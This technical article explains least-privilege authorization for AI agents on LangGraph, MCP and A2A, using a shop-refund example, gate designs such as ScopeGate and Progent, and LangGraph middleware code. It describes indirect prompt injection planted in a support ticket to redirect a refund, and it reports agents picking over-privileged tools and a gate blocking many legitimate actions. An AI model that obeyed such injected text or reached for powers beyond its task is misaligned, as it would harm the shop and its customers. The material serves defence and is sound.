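# Least-privilege authorization for AI agents built on LangGraph, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

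## Background: tool calls, permissions and the three systems involved

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step, such as a database search or a payment, and ordinary software carries it out. Each step uses somebody's authority. Authorization means deciding which steps are allowed. Under least-privilege authorization, the agent has only the permissions its current task needs. LangGraph, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) are widely used to build agents and connect them to other systems, and all three leave much of the authorization decision to developers.

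### How text becomes an action

A language model produces text. Without tools, it lists steps and the user performs them one by one, as Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. A tool is a function that the surrounding program offers to the model so that the user no longer has to perform these steps by hand.

The program sends the model the conversation so far, together with a definition of each tool: its name, a description in plain language, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes and their types. If the model selects a tool, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run that function with particular arguments. For a shop's refund tool, the call might look like this:

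```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "1042", "amount": 80, "destination": "original_payer"}
}
```

No money has moved yet. The program reads the call, looks up the function by name and runs it. It then adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model processes before writing more. The model may then make another tool call or answer the user, and the cycle repeats until the task is over.

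The program, not the model, usually holds the passwords and keys, and it uses them based on what the model writes. Tool results go into the same context as the user's instructions, so the body of an email or a support ticket appears beside the user's actual request.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat the tool call as the natural place for a permission check, because that is when a plan starts to affect the outside world. Their review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions.

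### LangGraph, MCP and A2A

LangGraph is a framework from the company LangChain for running agents over long tasks, and it works inside the application. LangChain's *LangGraph overview* presents the ability to mix fixed, hand-written steps with model-driven ones as a main strength. The developer describes the workflow as a graph, which LangChain's *Graph API* divides into a shared state, nodes that do work and update the state, and edges that determine which node runs next. Nodes and edges are ordinary functions, so a developer can put any code between the model and a tool, including a permission check. A ready-made node usually handles the tools. According to LangChain's *ToolNode* reference, it takes the tool calls from a message, runs the matching functions and returns their results as messages. If the functions run in the same process as the agent, the whole exchange happens in memory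 and no outside system can refuse it.

MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, covers communication between an application and its tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host (the AI application), clients (connectors inside the host, each connected to exactly one server) and servers (the programs that offer tools, either on the same machine or across a network). A client sends a `tools/list` request to learn what a server offers and a `tools/call` request to use it. The full conversation stays with the host. This protects the user's privacy, but a refund server may therefore receive a refund request without the ticket that led to it. Since the July 2026 version, the protocol has been stateless, so requests no longer belong to a session. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), implementers spend most of their integration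 time on authorization.

A2A covers the boundary between agents, often across companies. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes version 1.0 as the first stable specification. The case for a separate protocol is that a tool normally takes structured input and gives a predictable answer, whereas another agent can plan, keep state and hold a long exchange. A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* gives the example of a car repair shop, where the mechanic's agent runs a diagnostic scanner through MCP, then uses A2A to ask a parts supplier's agent whether a part is in stock. Agents find one another's skills through a published document called the Agent Card. A2A does not cover what the supplier's agent does internally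 to answer, including which tools it calls.

### The running example

Ana works in customer support at an online shop. The shop lets her refund up to 200 dollars, and only to the original payer. She works with an AI agent that runs on LangGraph. The agent reads customers' tickets, issues refunds through an MCP server and arranges returns with a carrier's agent over A2A.

One ticket concerns an order that cost 80 dollars. In the ticket, an attacker has planted an instruction to refund 480 dollars to a different account. Ana has not noticed the instruction or asked for the refund, but her agent reads the whole ticket.

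### The vocabulary of permission

A principal is a person, organization, application or agent whose authority a system can represent and limit. Ana and the shop are both principals. Her agent may be one too, if the shop gives it its own identity.

Authentication establishes who a principal is, and authorization determines whether that principal may do a particular thing. People often confuse the two, and Surapani and colleagues separate them because they fail in different ways. A valid credential lets the refund server verify that a request came from the shop's support agent, but it doesn't establish whether Ana may send 480 dollars to a stranger.

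Least privilege is hard to practise with fixed permissions, because a set wide enough for all of an agent's tasks will probably be too wide for each of them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older, broad kind of access token. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that the user can reach. A narrower token would fix this for the first task but get in the way of the next one, which might be to repair a failing build. The assistant could instead ask the user to approve every extension of its permissions. According to one vendor's figures, cited in the paper, users approved 93% of its coding agent's prompts. This could mean that nearly all the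 requests were fine, but it could equally mean that people had stopped reading them.

Complete mediation is the rule that a system must check every access when it happens. A check at startup is not enough, because an agent that starts with a legitimate task may later read a malicious ticket.

A confused deputy is a component that is induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Agents are prone to this problem because they separate roles that used to be combined. As Surapani and colleagues point out, the user who requested the task, the component that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different entities. In the shop, the attacker can't issue refunds, but the agent can, and the attacker can write to the agent by opening a ticket.

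Prompt injection is the usual way to do this. An attacker places text where a model will process it, and the model follows the text as if it were an instruction from the user. The attacker doesn't need access to the shop's code. The injection is indirect when the text is in something the agent retrieves, such as a web page or a ticket.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models on injections that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, which companies might choose for high-volume work, attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average. For 15 flagship models, the average was 18.9%. These are rates of attempts, since the test environment blocked any real effect. Individual models varied widely. One flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, never attempted the action, while two of the cheaper models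 attempted it every time. Choosing a better model clearly helps, but a shop that handles thousands of tickets could not accept even a small failure rate if the model could move money without any other check.

### OAuth in brief

OAuth 2.0, an internet standard from 2012, lets an application act for a person without learning that person's password. MCP's authorization rules build on it. The standard has four roles:

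- The resource owner can grant access to something. In the textbook case this is the user.
- The client is the application that wants access, here the MCP client inside Ana's agent.
- The authorization server obtains the owner's consent, or applies a company's policy, and issues an access token.
- The resource server holds the thing in question and accepts or rejects the token. Here it is the refund server.

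The textbook case, which relies on personal consent, doesn't quite fit a workplace. The money belongs to the shop, and Ana's right to pay it out comes from her job, so company policy largely replaces that consent.

An access token is a credential that the client attaches to its requests. It typically carries scopes, which are labels for classes of permitted operations, such as `refunds:write`. The authorization server should also issue it for a specific audience, the only server that should accept it. If the audience is the refund server, the server that stores tickets should reject the token even though it is genuine. Otherwise, any server that received a token could try to use it on other servers.

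Scopes are coarse. A scope like `refunds:write` permits refunds in general and ordinarily can't express a limit such as "up to 200 dollars, to the original payer". A token with that scope would allow both the 80-dollar refund and the 480-dollar one.

### Seeing a tool and being allowed to use it

Developers can limit an agent by choosing which tools to show it before the model writes anything. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating and contrasts it with per-call authorization, which decides whether a principal may make a specific call, with specific argument values, in the current session. Per-call authorization depends on what the call contains, so it can't happen until the call exists.

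Choosing which tools to show the model is worthwhile because a model that isn't shown a refund tool is unlikely to request a refund. LangChain's *Dynamic tool calling in LangGraph agents* announcement suggests, for instance, withholding sensitive actions until the agent has run an authentication tool. But once the refund tool is on the list, the list doesn't restrict which amounts or accounts the model can request.

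Hiding a tool from the model may not disable it. LangChain's support article *Progressive tool disclosure with Deep Agents* covers agents with so many tools that the definitions crowd the model's context. Its recipe registers all the tools, 45 in the sample code, with the component that executes calls, then filters the list that the model receives on each turn. This is a sensible way to save space, but it would be a weak security measure because the executor can still run the tools missing from the model's list.

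The schema does not close the gap. It can reject an amount that consists of letters, but a valid number such as 480 will pass, and so may the attacker's account number. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with real LangChain tools and a simulated merchant system. A fixed tool call stood in for the output of a compromised model. The framework's normal dispatch executed the call, which changed the merchant's payout account to the attacker's. Because the call was fixed in advance, the demonstration shows how the framework handles a bad call but does not measure how often a model would write one.

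*Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lets a server tailor its tool list to the caller's scopes, but separately requires the server to implement access controls. It also covers identifiers passed from one call to the next, such as a shopping basket number. Having the identifier does not prove a right to the basket, so a server that authenticates its callers should check that right on every call. By the same reasoning, knowing an order number does not entitle a caller to a refund.

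Narrower tools reduce the need for the second control but don't eliminate it. A refund tool with no `destination` argument, which always pays the original payer, removes one of the attacker's two choices, and the shop would be wise to build it that way. The amount is harder to restrict through the tool's design. Ana's limit is 200 dollars and a supervisor's might be 1,000, so whether a given refund is allowed depends on who is asking. The shop could build a separate tool for each limit, but something would still have to check, at the time of the call, which tool this person may use.

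Ana needs the refund tool, so it has to be visible to her agent. The refund she wants and the one the attacker wants are calls to the same tool that differ only in their arguments. An authorization gate is meant to tell them apart. It is a check outside the model that allows or denies each proposed call before it runs.

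## How a single tool call is checked

An authorization gate needs the call itself, meaning the tool's name and the arguments that the model wrote. It also needs a policy, and some context that the application supplies, such as which user has logged in, what the task is and which session it belongs to. From these it computes one answer:

```
decide(call, context, policy) = ALLOW or DENY
```

The model should control only the call. If text planted in a ticket got the agent to add an argument setting Ana's role to supervisor, the gate would ignore that argument because it takes her role from her login.

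The policy decision point determines whether a tool call is allowed, and the policy enforcement point then passes or blocks it. They may sit in one function or on separate machines, but every route to the tool has to go through the enforcement point, because a call that bypasses it can run even if the decision was to deny it.

### ScopeGate, step by step

Mellafe Zuvic built a small gate called ScopeGate that does both jobs. No language model takes part in its decisions. It runs through these checks in order and denies the call at the first one that fails:

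1. The policy must list the tool. A misspelled version of a listed tool fails too.
2. Where the policy restricts an argument to certain values, the value in the call must be one of them.
3. If the tool moves money, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the tool changes something and the policy asks for an idempotency key, the context must contain one. The key identifies one intended operation, so that the receiving system can recognize a repeated request and avoid paying twice.

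A call goes ahead only if it passes all of these checks. Any other call is denied, including one that causes an error in the gate.

For Ana, the shop's policy might look like this:

```json
{
  "issue_refund": {
    "allowed_values": {"destination": ["original_payer"]},
    "amount_field": "amount",
    "ceiling": 200,
    "needs_idempotency_key": true
  }
}
```

The 80-dollar refund runs because it calls a listed tool, goes to the original payer, is under the ceiling and has a key attached by the application. The attacker's 480-dollar refund fails the second check because its destination is not on the list, so the gate never checks the amount. If the attacker had requested 480 dollars to the original payer, the third check would have stopped the refund.

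The published algorithm sets the ceiling per tool, not per person. A supervisor may refund more than Ana, so the shop would have to load a different policy depending on who has logged in.

Some bad refunds would still pass. A 180-dollar refund to the original payer is under the ceiling even if the order cost only 80 dollars. To catch it, the gate or the refund server would have to look up the order. ScopeGate also checks each call separately, so a dishonest customer with several orders could collect several refunds that are each under the ceiling. The idempotency key doesn't prevent this because each refund is a separate operation. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting the combined effect of many calls one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

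The current version of ScopeGate allows a payment only if it can confirm that the amount is a real number within the range, and it denies anything it can't interpret. A simpler rule, such as "deny if the amount is greater than 200", would let through NaN ("not a number"), a special numeric value for which every greater-than or less-than comparison is false. An early prototype had this bug, and Mellafe Zuvic's own tests found it.

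The gate must also deny a call if it hits an error while checking it. Otherwise, an attacker could get a call through by finding an input that crashes the gate. This means that a bug or an outage in the gate also stops legitimate refunds. For payments, that is usually the better outcome, since a late refund is easier to fix than a stolen one.

### How well ScopeGate did in tests

Mellafe Zuvic wrote 48 unauthorized calls with altered names, wrong data types, unusual numbers and missing keys, and ScopeGate denied them all. A language model, GLM-5.2, then played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the gate's reason for each denial so that it could adapt. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, and the gate denied all of these too. Of the other 11 attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless calls that the gate allowed. In a separate test, the gate allowed all ten legitimate calls from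 two other models.

These are good results on a small scale. The payments were mocked, and one author designed both the gate and its tests. The tests included only ten legitimate calls, and a gate that wrongly blocked one such call in five would still have about a one-in-ten chance of allowing all ten. Because ScopeGate follows fixed rules, the tests mostly show that the code applies those rules correctly and don't show whether a real shop could write the right rules.

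### Who writes the policy

Mellafe Zuvic holds that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly. This applies to rules drafted in advance and to anything loaded at the start of a session or refreshed later. The policy must also stay fixed for the whole conversation. Otherwise the check becomes circular, because an injection that can change the account in a call could also change the list of permitted accounts.

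Like other fixed permissions, operator-written rules have to cover every task the agent might do, so the shop's policy lets Ana's agent refund up to 200 dollars even when she has asked only for a summary of the morning's tickets. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, proposes treating the user's request as the grant of permission, so that asking an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob authorizes only that transfer. This approach needs something to turn the request into a rule, and a language model is the obvious candidate.

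#### Progent: a model writes the rules and a solver checks the changes

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate whose rules allow or forbid a named tool under conditions on its arguments, such as an amount of at most 80. Rules that forbid take precedence, and the gate blocks any call that no rule matches. By default, it returns the reason for a block to the agent, so that the agent can continue the task another way. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted, and then proposes changes as tool results come in.

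Those results may contain an injection, so Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If the current policy already allows every call that the proposed one would allow, the change only narrows the agent's permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the change expands them and needs approval. For example, Progent would automatically lower a refund limit from $200 to $80, but raising it from $200 to $480 would need approval because the new policy would allow a $300 refund that the current one blocks. An injection may mislead the model that writes the policy, but it can't expand the agent's permissions unless the approver agrees.

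Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The agent was no worse at its tasks with Progent. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten other scenarios, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both tests used GPT-4o, an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most AgentDojo attacks without Progent, the share still fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

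These figures come from runs in which the approver accepted every expansion, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore made no difference to the results, which depended on the model-written policies. On AgentDojo, the first policy without later updates cut the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have fairly little to check.

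Hand-written rules stopped every attack on Agent Security Bench, doing better than model-written ones. The model-written rules failed mostly on malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. An operator who knows which tools to trust has an advantage over a model that relies on descriptions.

#### MiniScope: a hierarchy of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu et al., 2025) groups tool calls into a hierarchy in which broad permissions contain narrower ones, then looks for the smallest set of permissions that covers the task. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope derives the hierarchy from how OAuth scopes contain one another. Where the hierarchy leaves a choice, MiniScope uses an integer program, a standard optimization method, to pick the set with the lowest assigned penalty. Zhu and colleagues report that MiniScope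 adds 1–6% to the running time of an ordinary agent and grants fewer permissions than a baseline in which a language model chooses them.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that some other work does not discuss whether the best set of permissions is unique. Suppose an agent could correct a charge with either permission to refund any order up to 200 dollars or permission to edit everything about one order. Neither permission contains the other, so there is no "least" privilege until somebody decides which is worse to grant. MiniScope's cost model encodes that judgement. Permissions based on OAuth scopes would also be too coarse to distinguish a legitimate refund from an attacker's.

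#### FAVA: a model extracts the permissions from the task

*FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. Of the public projects studied, 90% had rules about the order of steps, such as running tests before committing code, and over 40% had nested conditions. The shop might similarly forbid refunds until the warehouse has received the return. ScopeGate's checks as published can't express that rule because they don't consider earlier events.

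In FAVA, a language model reads the task and fills in a structured record of the data and systems involved, the actions the task permits or forbids, the steps that must come first, and the places where information may go. Each entry links to the passage that supports it. Ordinary code turns the record into a graph, and an SMT solver checks the next action against the graph and a fixed policy. As the agent works, the system adds new observations to the graph and repeats the check before each action with outside effects. The initial extraction and graph-building took 18.9 seconds on average in one test. The later checks typically took less than a millisecond.

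In 801 test cases, FAVA made the right decision 90.5% of the time. It blocked 98.9% of violations but allowed only 57.7% of legitimate actions.

FAVA was right in all 190 cases where the benchmark supplied a trace of events with its own evidence attached, and in another 35 cases about files and complete tasks. It did worse on the two remaining sets, OctoBench and OpenAgentSafety, where it allowed 3 of 72 legitimate actions. Blocking every action would have scored 92.6% on OctoBench, compared with FAVA's 90.8%, and 84.4% on OpenAgentSafety, the same as FAVA.

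Zhang and colleagues chose to deny whenever the risk was unclear, which explains much of this. They trace the errors to the extraction step. In one case the model missed a project's testing requirements, so the solver had no rule to enforce and let the action through. In another, the agent quoted a user's offensive remark in an apology, and FAVA blocked the message as abusive. The solver's guarantee applies to the graph, which may not match what the user meant.

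#### Can a model be trusted with the policy?

A policy is harder to manipulate if the model writes it before reading untrusted text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents in which the host program turns a prediction of the permissions needed into a ceiling for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. An injection in a file therefore cannot raise that ceiling. Progent's first policy is protected in the same way if the user's request is harmless. Neither design would help if an attacker had tampered with the policy-writing model. Mellafe Zuvic takes that threat seriously, which helps explain the ban on model-drafted rules.

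How tight a policy can be also depends on the wording of the request. If Ana writes "refund 80 dollars on order 1042 to the customer", a model can turn this into a rule much tighter than the shop's general limit, and that rule blocks the 180-dollar refund that ScopeGate would allow. But people like agents partly because they accept vague requests. If Ana writes "deal with this ticket", the amount is in the ticket, next to the attacker's instruction. A policy written before the agent reads the ticket must then either leave refunds out, so that somebody has to approve adding them, or permit them so broadly that it is no tighter than the shop's general limit.

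The shop could combine the two kinds of policy, because Progent supports fixed, hand-written policies that take priority over the model's. It could forbid refunds above 200 dollars or to any other account, and let the model write narrower rules within those limits. The shop would have to write the limits as prohibitions, because Progent consults the model's policy only if the fixed policy neither allows nor forbids the call. A fixed rule that allowed refunds up to 200 dollars would let all of them through without a check against the model's narrower rules.

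With prohibitions in place, a mistaken or manipulated model could block legitimate work or fail to narrow the permissions, but it could not let the agent exceed the shop's limits. Although this arrangement breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule as written, it seems better for an agent with such varied tasks, as long as the hard limits never depend on a model.

None of these policies stops an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, and Shi and colleagues state that Progent cannot prevent such attacks. If a ticket tricks the agent into refunding $80 for an order that nobody returned, the call may look exactly like a legitimate one. Catching it would require more information, such as whether the order was returned or where the instruction came from.

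### Instructions that change partway through

Permissions tailored to one request go out of date when the request changes. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book flights for two passengers, each with a price cap, and then moves one passenger's flight to another day. The agent could keep using the old approval, which is unsafe, or discard everything and ask again about both passengers, which is tedious. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores the approval as a graph, so that only the part affected by the change lapses.

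Some nodes in the graph hold what the user has authorized, such as a price cap. Others hold facts from a trusted source, such as the current fare, or values computed from these, such as the payment. Links show which nodes depend on which, and every node has a version number. When a node changes, the system invalidates only what depends on it.

If the cap is 100 dollars and the fare is 80, the payment is authorized. If the fare rises to 120, the payment is no longer authorized, and the system requests only the missing permission, which is a higher cap for that one passenger. If the action breaks a business rule that the user cannot waive, the system blocks it outright.

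Some consequences of an action need separate approval. For example, a traveller who pays a $348 fare with a non-refundable $500 certificate loses $152, and approving the booking doesn't count as accepting that loss. Just before the action runs, the system confirms that the versions it checked are still current.

If the shop's customer decides to keep one of the two items, Ana might lower the refund from 80 dollars to 50. Her authority for the 80-dollar payment would lapse, but she would not have to approve the destination again.

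Wang and colleagues tested the graph on simulated customer-service conversations, 50 about airline bookings and 114 about retail orders, with three models. Without a gate, the agents made at least one unsafe change in 75 of the 492 runs. This fell to 8 with the graph and 45 with Progent. Progent also interfered more with the agents' tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success on the retail tasks fell from 87.7% to 63.2% under Progent and to 85.1% under the graph.

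This comparison is not quite fair to Progent, which is mainly meant to stop injections, because these tasks mostly test whether agents follow company policy. The graph also needs a developer to write out each tool's dependencies and business rules in advance, and its results depend on those being correct.

The same team used a synthetic test to isolate the benefit of partial updates. In each case, some permission or fact changed, and the system could get at most four answers to its requests for missing evidence or approval. A version that reused old approvals finished 87.5% of the cases, but only 14.3% of its actions were safe. A version that started from scratch took no unsafe actions but finished only a quarter of the cases. The graph also took no unsafe actions, and it finished 91.7%.

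### Choosing among permitted tools

A gate can permit several ways to do a task, some of them far more powerful than necessary. Suppose the shop's agent can correct a charge with the refund tool or with a tool that edits the accounts directly. If the policy allows both calls, the gate will let either through.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how agents choose between ordinary and more powerful tools. Each of their 544 scenarios offered three of each kind. Any of the six could complete the task, but calls to the ordinary tools ran into temporary errors. Six of the 11 models used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and two others.

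These scenarios had no attacker. Failures seem to cause much of the behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, and after trying two ordinary ones in 35. The reviewers discarded scenarios where it was unclear which tools were more powerful, so the figures apply to the easier comparisons.

Parkinson and colleagues cite this finding in their proposal for elastic least privilege, which puts a price on authority and shows it to the agent. The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow others for a limited time, within bounds that its owner sets, and pays for them from a budget that refills gradually. The cost per minute is

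```
cost = s × sum of (h × w) over all borrowed permissions
```

Here w is the power of a permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h grows when the agent makes repeated requests. The factor s grows as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input together with sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. In this example, s is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The system refuses to add the third, however much budget remains. When the budget runs out, the agent loses all the permissions it has borrowed.

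In a simulated example, a coding agent fixes a failing build. It borrows write access only when needed and returns it afterwards, spending 93 units in total. Borrowing read and write access for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240. In a second example, an injected instruction makes the agent seek out its user's private code. The agent gains access to eight repositories before its budget runs out, and the system blocks it from publishing anything. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so the simulation is not evidence that the model works.

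They also acknowledge that a budget limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but does not necessarily limit harm. A fraudulent payment takes only a moment. Forbidding the combination of all three properties would also be awkward for the shop, because Ana's agent reads text from strangers, sees customers' records and pays out money as part of its ordinary work. The shop would need an exception for each refund, or it would have to split the job between separate sessions and clean the information that passes between them.

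The proposal also assumes that agents will respond to the price. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version of the idea on eight models. They reused the 544 scenarios and gave each tool's description a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10, but their test had no budget or enforcement.

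The largest drop was in Qwen3.5-397B, which used a powerful tool too early in 19.1% of scenarios, down from 38.4%. But it often tried the ordinary tools first and then used the powerful one anyway. The share of scenarios it completed without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. When the prompt also told it to prefer the least privilege and to retry after a failure, that share reached 51.1%. Labels that gave response times instead of privileges did not reduce early use of powerful tools in any model, so the content of the labels mattered.

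Parkinson and colleagues conclude that such labels can complement enforcement but not replace it. Leaving the accounts-editing tool out of Ana's policy is the more dependable fix for the shop. If the refund server then goes down for ten minutes, the customer has to wait until it is back up.

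## Adding the check to LangGraph and similar frameworks

LangGraph has several places where an authorization check can run, but the developer has to write the check. The best place depends on how a call gets from the model to the tool.

### The path of a call

After reading the ticket, the model in Ana's agent returns a message with a list of tool calls. An edge in the graph sends the run to the tool node if the list has any entries and ends the run otherwise. LangChain's *tool node* reference includes a ready-made function for this routing, `tools_condition`.

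The guide LangChain's *Interrupts* has a hand-written tool node that works roughly like this:

```python
def run_tools(state):
    replies = []
    for call in state["messages"][-1].tool_calls:
        tool = tools_by_name[call["name"]]   # find the tool by name
        output = tool.invoke(call["args"])   # check the schema, then run it
        replies.append(ToolMessage(content=str(output), tool_call_id=call["id"]))
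    return {"messages": replies}
```

`tools_by_name` is a dictionary of the tools the developer registered. `invoke` checks the arguments against the tool's schema and then runs the function. The reply includes the ID of the tool call. The ready-made `ToolNode` follows the same steps and can run several calls in parallel.

If the model writes the refund amount as "eighty", LangChain's `ToolNode` by default returns a description of the error so the model can correct the call. If the refund function itself fails, the node passes the error to the application. The attacker's 480-dollar refund causes no error.

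### What three frameworks check by default

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex (another agent framework) and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic looked for fixed code that checks a call's argument values against a policy after the model writes the call, and that denies the call if the check fails.

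| Framework | Audited version | What it checks by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Commits `00ad96c` and `bdb323e` | The tool exists and, in common cases, the arguments fit its schema |
| LlamaIndex | 0.14.23, commit `520aa4e` | The tool exists |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Commits `0b4961f` and `f54c9e6` | The action is on a fixed list, and the Stripe key covers that type of operation |

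None of them checked the values against a policy. In LlamaIndex, a call to an unknown tool produces a "not found" message for the model but no security event, so an attacker's wrong guesses trigger no alert. The Stripe toolkit passes on the amount, currency, customer and redirect address the model wrote. A restricted Stripe key can block all refunds, but it doesn't limit Ana's refunds to 200 dollars.

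Mellafe Zuvic did not attack any live service and does not claim to have found a vulnerability in the usual sense. All three projects leave this check to the developer by design. The audit could not cover Stripe's hosted MCP server, which may add its own checks.

The finding is easy to verify, since anyone can read the same commits, but it doesn't show how many applications lack a gate. A general framework can hardly be expected to come with a shop's refund limits. But it could block a payment tool until the developer supplies a policy, and none of these frameworks did.

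LangChain's default has not changed since. In the current reference, `ToolNode` has an optional wrapper for checks, which defaults to `None`. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested the later versions LangChain 1.4.4 and LangGraph 1.2.10 and found that they still ran approved calls without rechecking the approval. LangChain 1.4.6 improved human review, but it still applies only to tools the developer lists.

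### Where to attach the gate

| Where the check sits | What it sees | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside each tool function | The arguments, and the runtime information if the function requests it | Any tool that the developer forgot to wrap |
| `wrap_tool_call` middleware | The call, the tool, the agent's state and the runtime information | Tools that run outside this agent |
| A `ToolNode` with a wrapper | The same as the middleware | Tools in another `ToolNode`, or tools that ordinary code calls directly |
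| A policy node before the tool node | All the calls in the model's message, and the state | Any route to the tools that skips the policy node |
| Human approval | The proposed call, as the application displays it | Tools that the developer did not list for review |
| Callbacks | Events during the run, for logging | Every call, because callbacks don't block |

Middleware is code that LangChain runs at fixed points in an agent's cycle. According to LangChain's *wrap_tool_call* reference, this hook receives the request and a handler, the function that runs the tool. The hook can call the handler once, several times or not at all, according to LangChain's *Custom middleware* guide. The gate denies a call by returning without calling the handler.

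An authorization gate seems to belong last in the middleware list, although LangChain's general advice is to put critical middleware first. The hooks are nested, with the first middleware on the outside, so any middleware listed after the gate could change the arguments once the gate had approved them, or run the tool again without another check.

Developers who build their own graph can attach the same kind of function to `ToolNode`. They can also put a policy node between the model and the tools. That node receives all the calls in a message together, so it could deny two 150-dollar refunds that together exceed Ana's limit. But it checks only the calls routed through it. `ToolNode` also accepts calls directly, without a model message, and these would bypass the policy node. A wrapper on `ToolNode` would still check them.

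A check inside the refund function runs whichever agent or graph calls the function. But every tool needs its own check, and forgetting one leaves no visible sign. Callbacks are useful for keeping records, but Mellafe Zuvic points out that a callback's return value cannot block a call.

The middleware hook is a good place for the shop's main authorization check because it covers all the tools that Ana's agent runs. A second check inside the refund tool would add little overhead and catch some of what the hook misses.

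### A gate that fails closed

This gate uses the middleware hook. `decide` is the shop's own function, which could follow the same steps as ScopeGate:

```python
from langchain.agents.middleware import wrap_tool_call
from langchain.messages import ToolMessage

@wrap_tool_call
def authorization_gate(request, handler):
    call = request.tool_call
    try:
        decision = decide(call, request.runtime.context, POLICY)
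    except Exception:
        decision = "DENY"

    if decision != "ALLOW":
        return ToolMessage(
            content="The shop's policy does not allow this call.",
            tool_call_id=call["id"],
            status="error",
        )
    return handler(request)
```

The tool runs only if the decision is exactly `"ALLOW"`. A crash, an empty result or a misspelled decision leads to a denial. The model receives the denial as the tool's reply, so Ana's agent can continue with the rest of the ticket.

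The last line is outside the `try` block for two reasons. If the refund server paid the money and then lost its connection, a gate that caught the error would report the payment as denied even though it had gone through. LangGraph also pauses a run by raising an exception, and a gate that caught it would deny the call instead of waiting for a person's answer.

Agents that run asynchronously use a separate hook, `awrap_tool_call`, which needs the same check.

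### Whose permissions the gate checks

The gate takes Ana's identity from `request.runtime.context`. Her application fills in this object from her login when it starts the agent:

```python
@dataclass
class StaffContext:
    user_id: str

agent = create_agent(
    model=model,
    tools=[read_ticket, issue_refund],
    middleware=[authorization_gate],
    context_schema=StaffContext,
)

agent.invoke({"messages": [task]},
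             context=StaffContext(user_id=login.user_id))
```

The user ID is not one of the refund tool's arguments, so the model cannot supply a different one. When the tool runs, it can read the same object to fetch the right credential.

Agent state is a worse place for identity because hooks and tools can update it during a run, so a mistake in any of them could change whose permissions apply. An example in LangChain's middleware guide still stores a `user_id` there, next to a count of model calls. Passwords and access tokens are even less suitable, because LangGraph saves the state whenever a run pauses, and they would end up in the database that holds those saved copies.

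The application has to supply the context again when it resumes a paused run. If a supervisor approves one of Ana's refunds and the application builds the context from the supervisor's login, the rest of the run will have the supervisor's 1,000-dollar limit, even though the supervisor approved only one refund. The application should keep Ana as the user and record the supervisor's approval separately, for that call only.

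LangGraph's server, which runs deployed agents, has its own authentication and access rules that control who can open a thread (a saved conversation) and who can start a run in it. These rules can keep a customer out of Ana's threads, but they do not apply to the refunds her agent makes after she starts a run.

Approvals still depend on restricting access to threads, because the application uses the thread ID to find a paused run and continue it. If the server let anyone who knew the ID resume the thread, the attacker could answer the approval question in Ana's place.

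### Tools and subgraphs that the gate misses

An MCP server can add tools after the developer has finished the agent, and checks written inside each existing function will not cover them. A gate that denies unlisted tools handles this safely, but it also blocks useful new tools until someone adds them to the policy. LangChain's approval middleware instead lets unlisted tools run without review.

The policy should also identify the server that each tool comes from. Otherwise a tool from a new server could use the name `issue_refund` and inherit the permissions of the shop's own tool.

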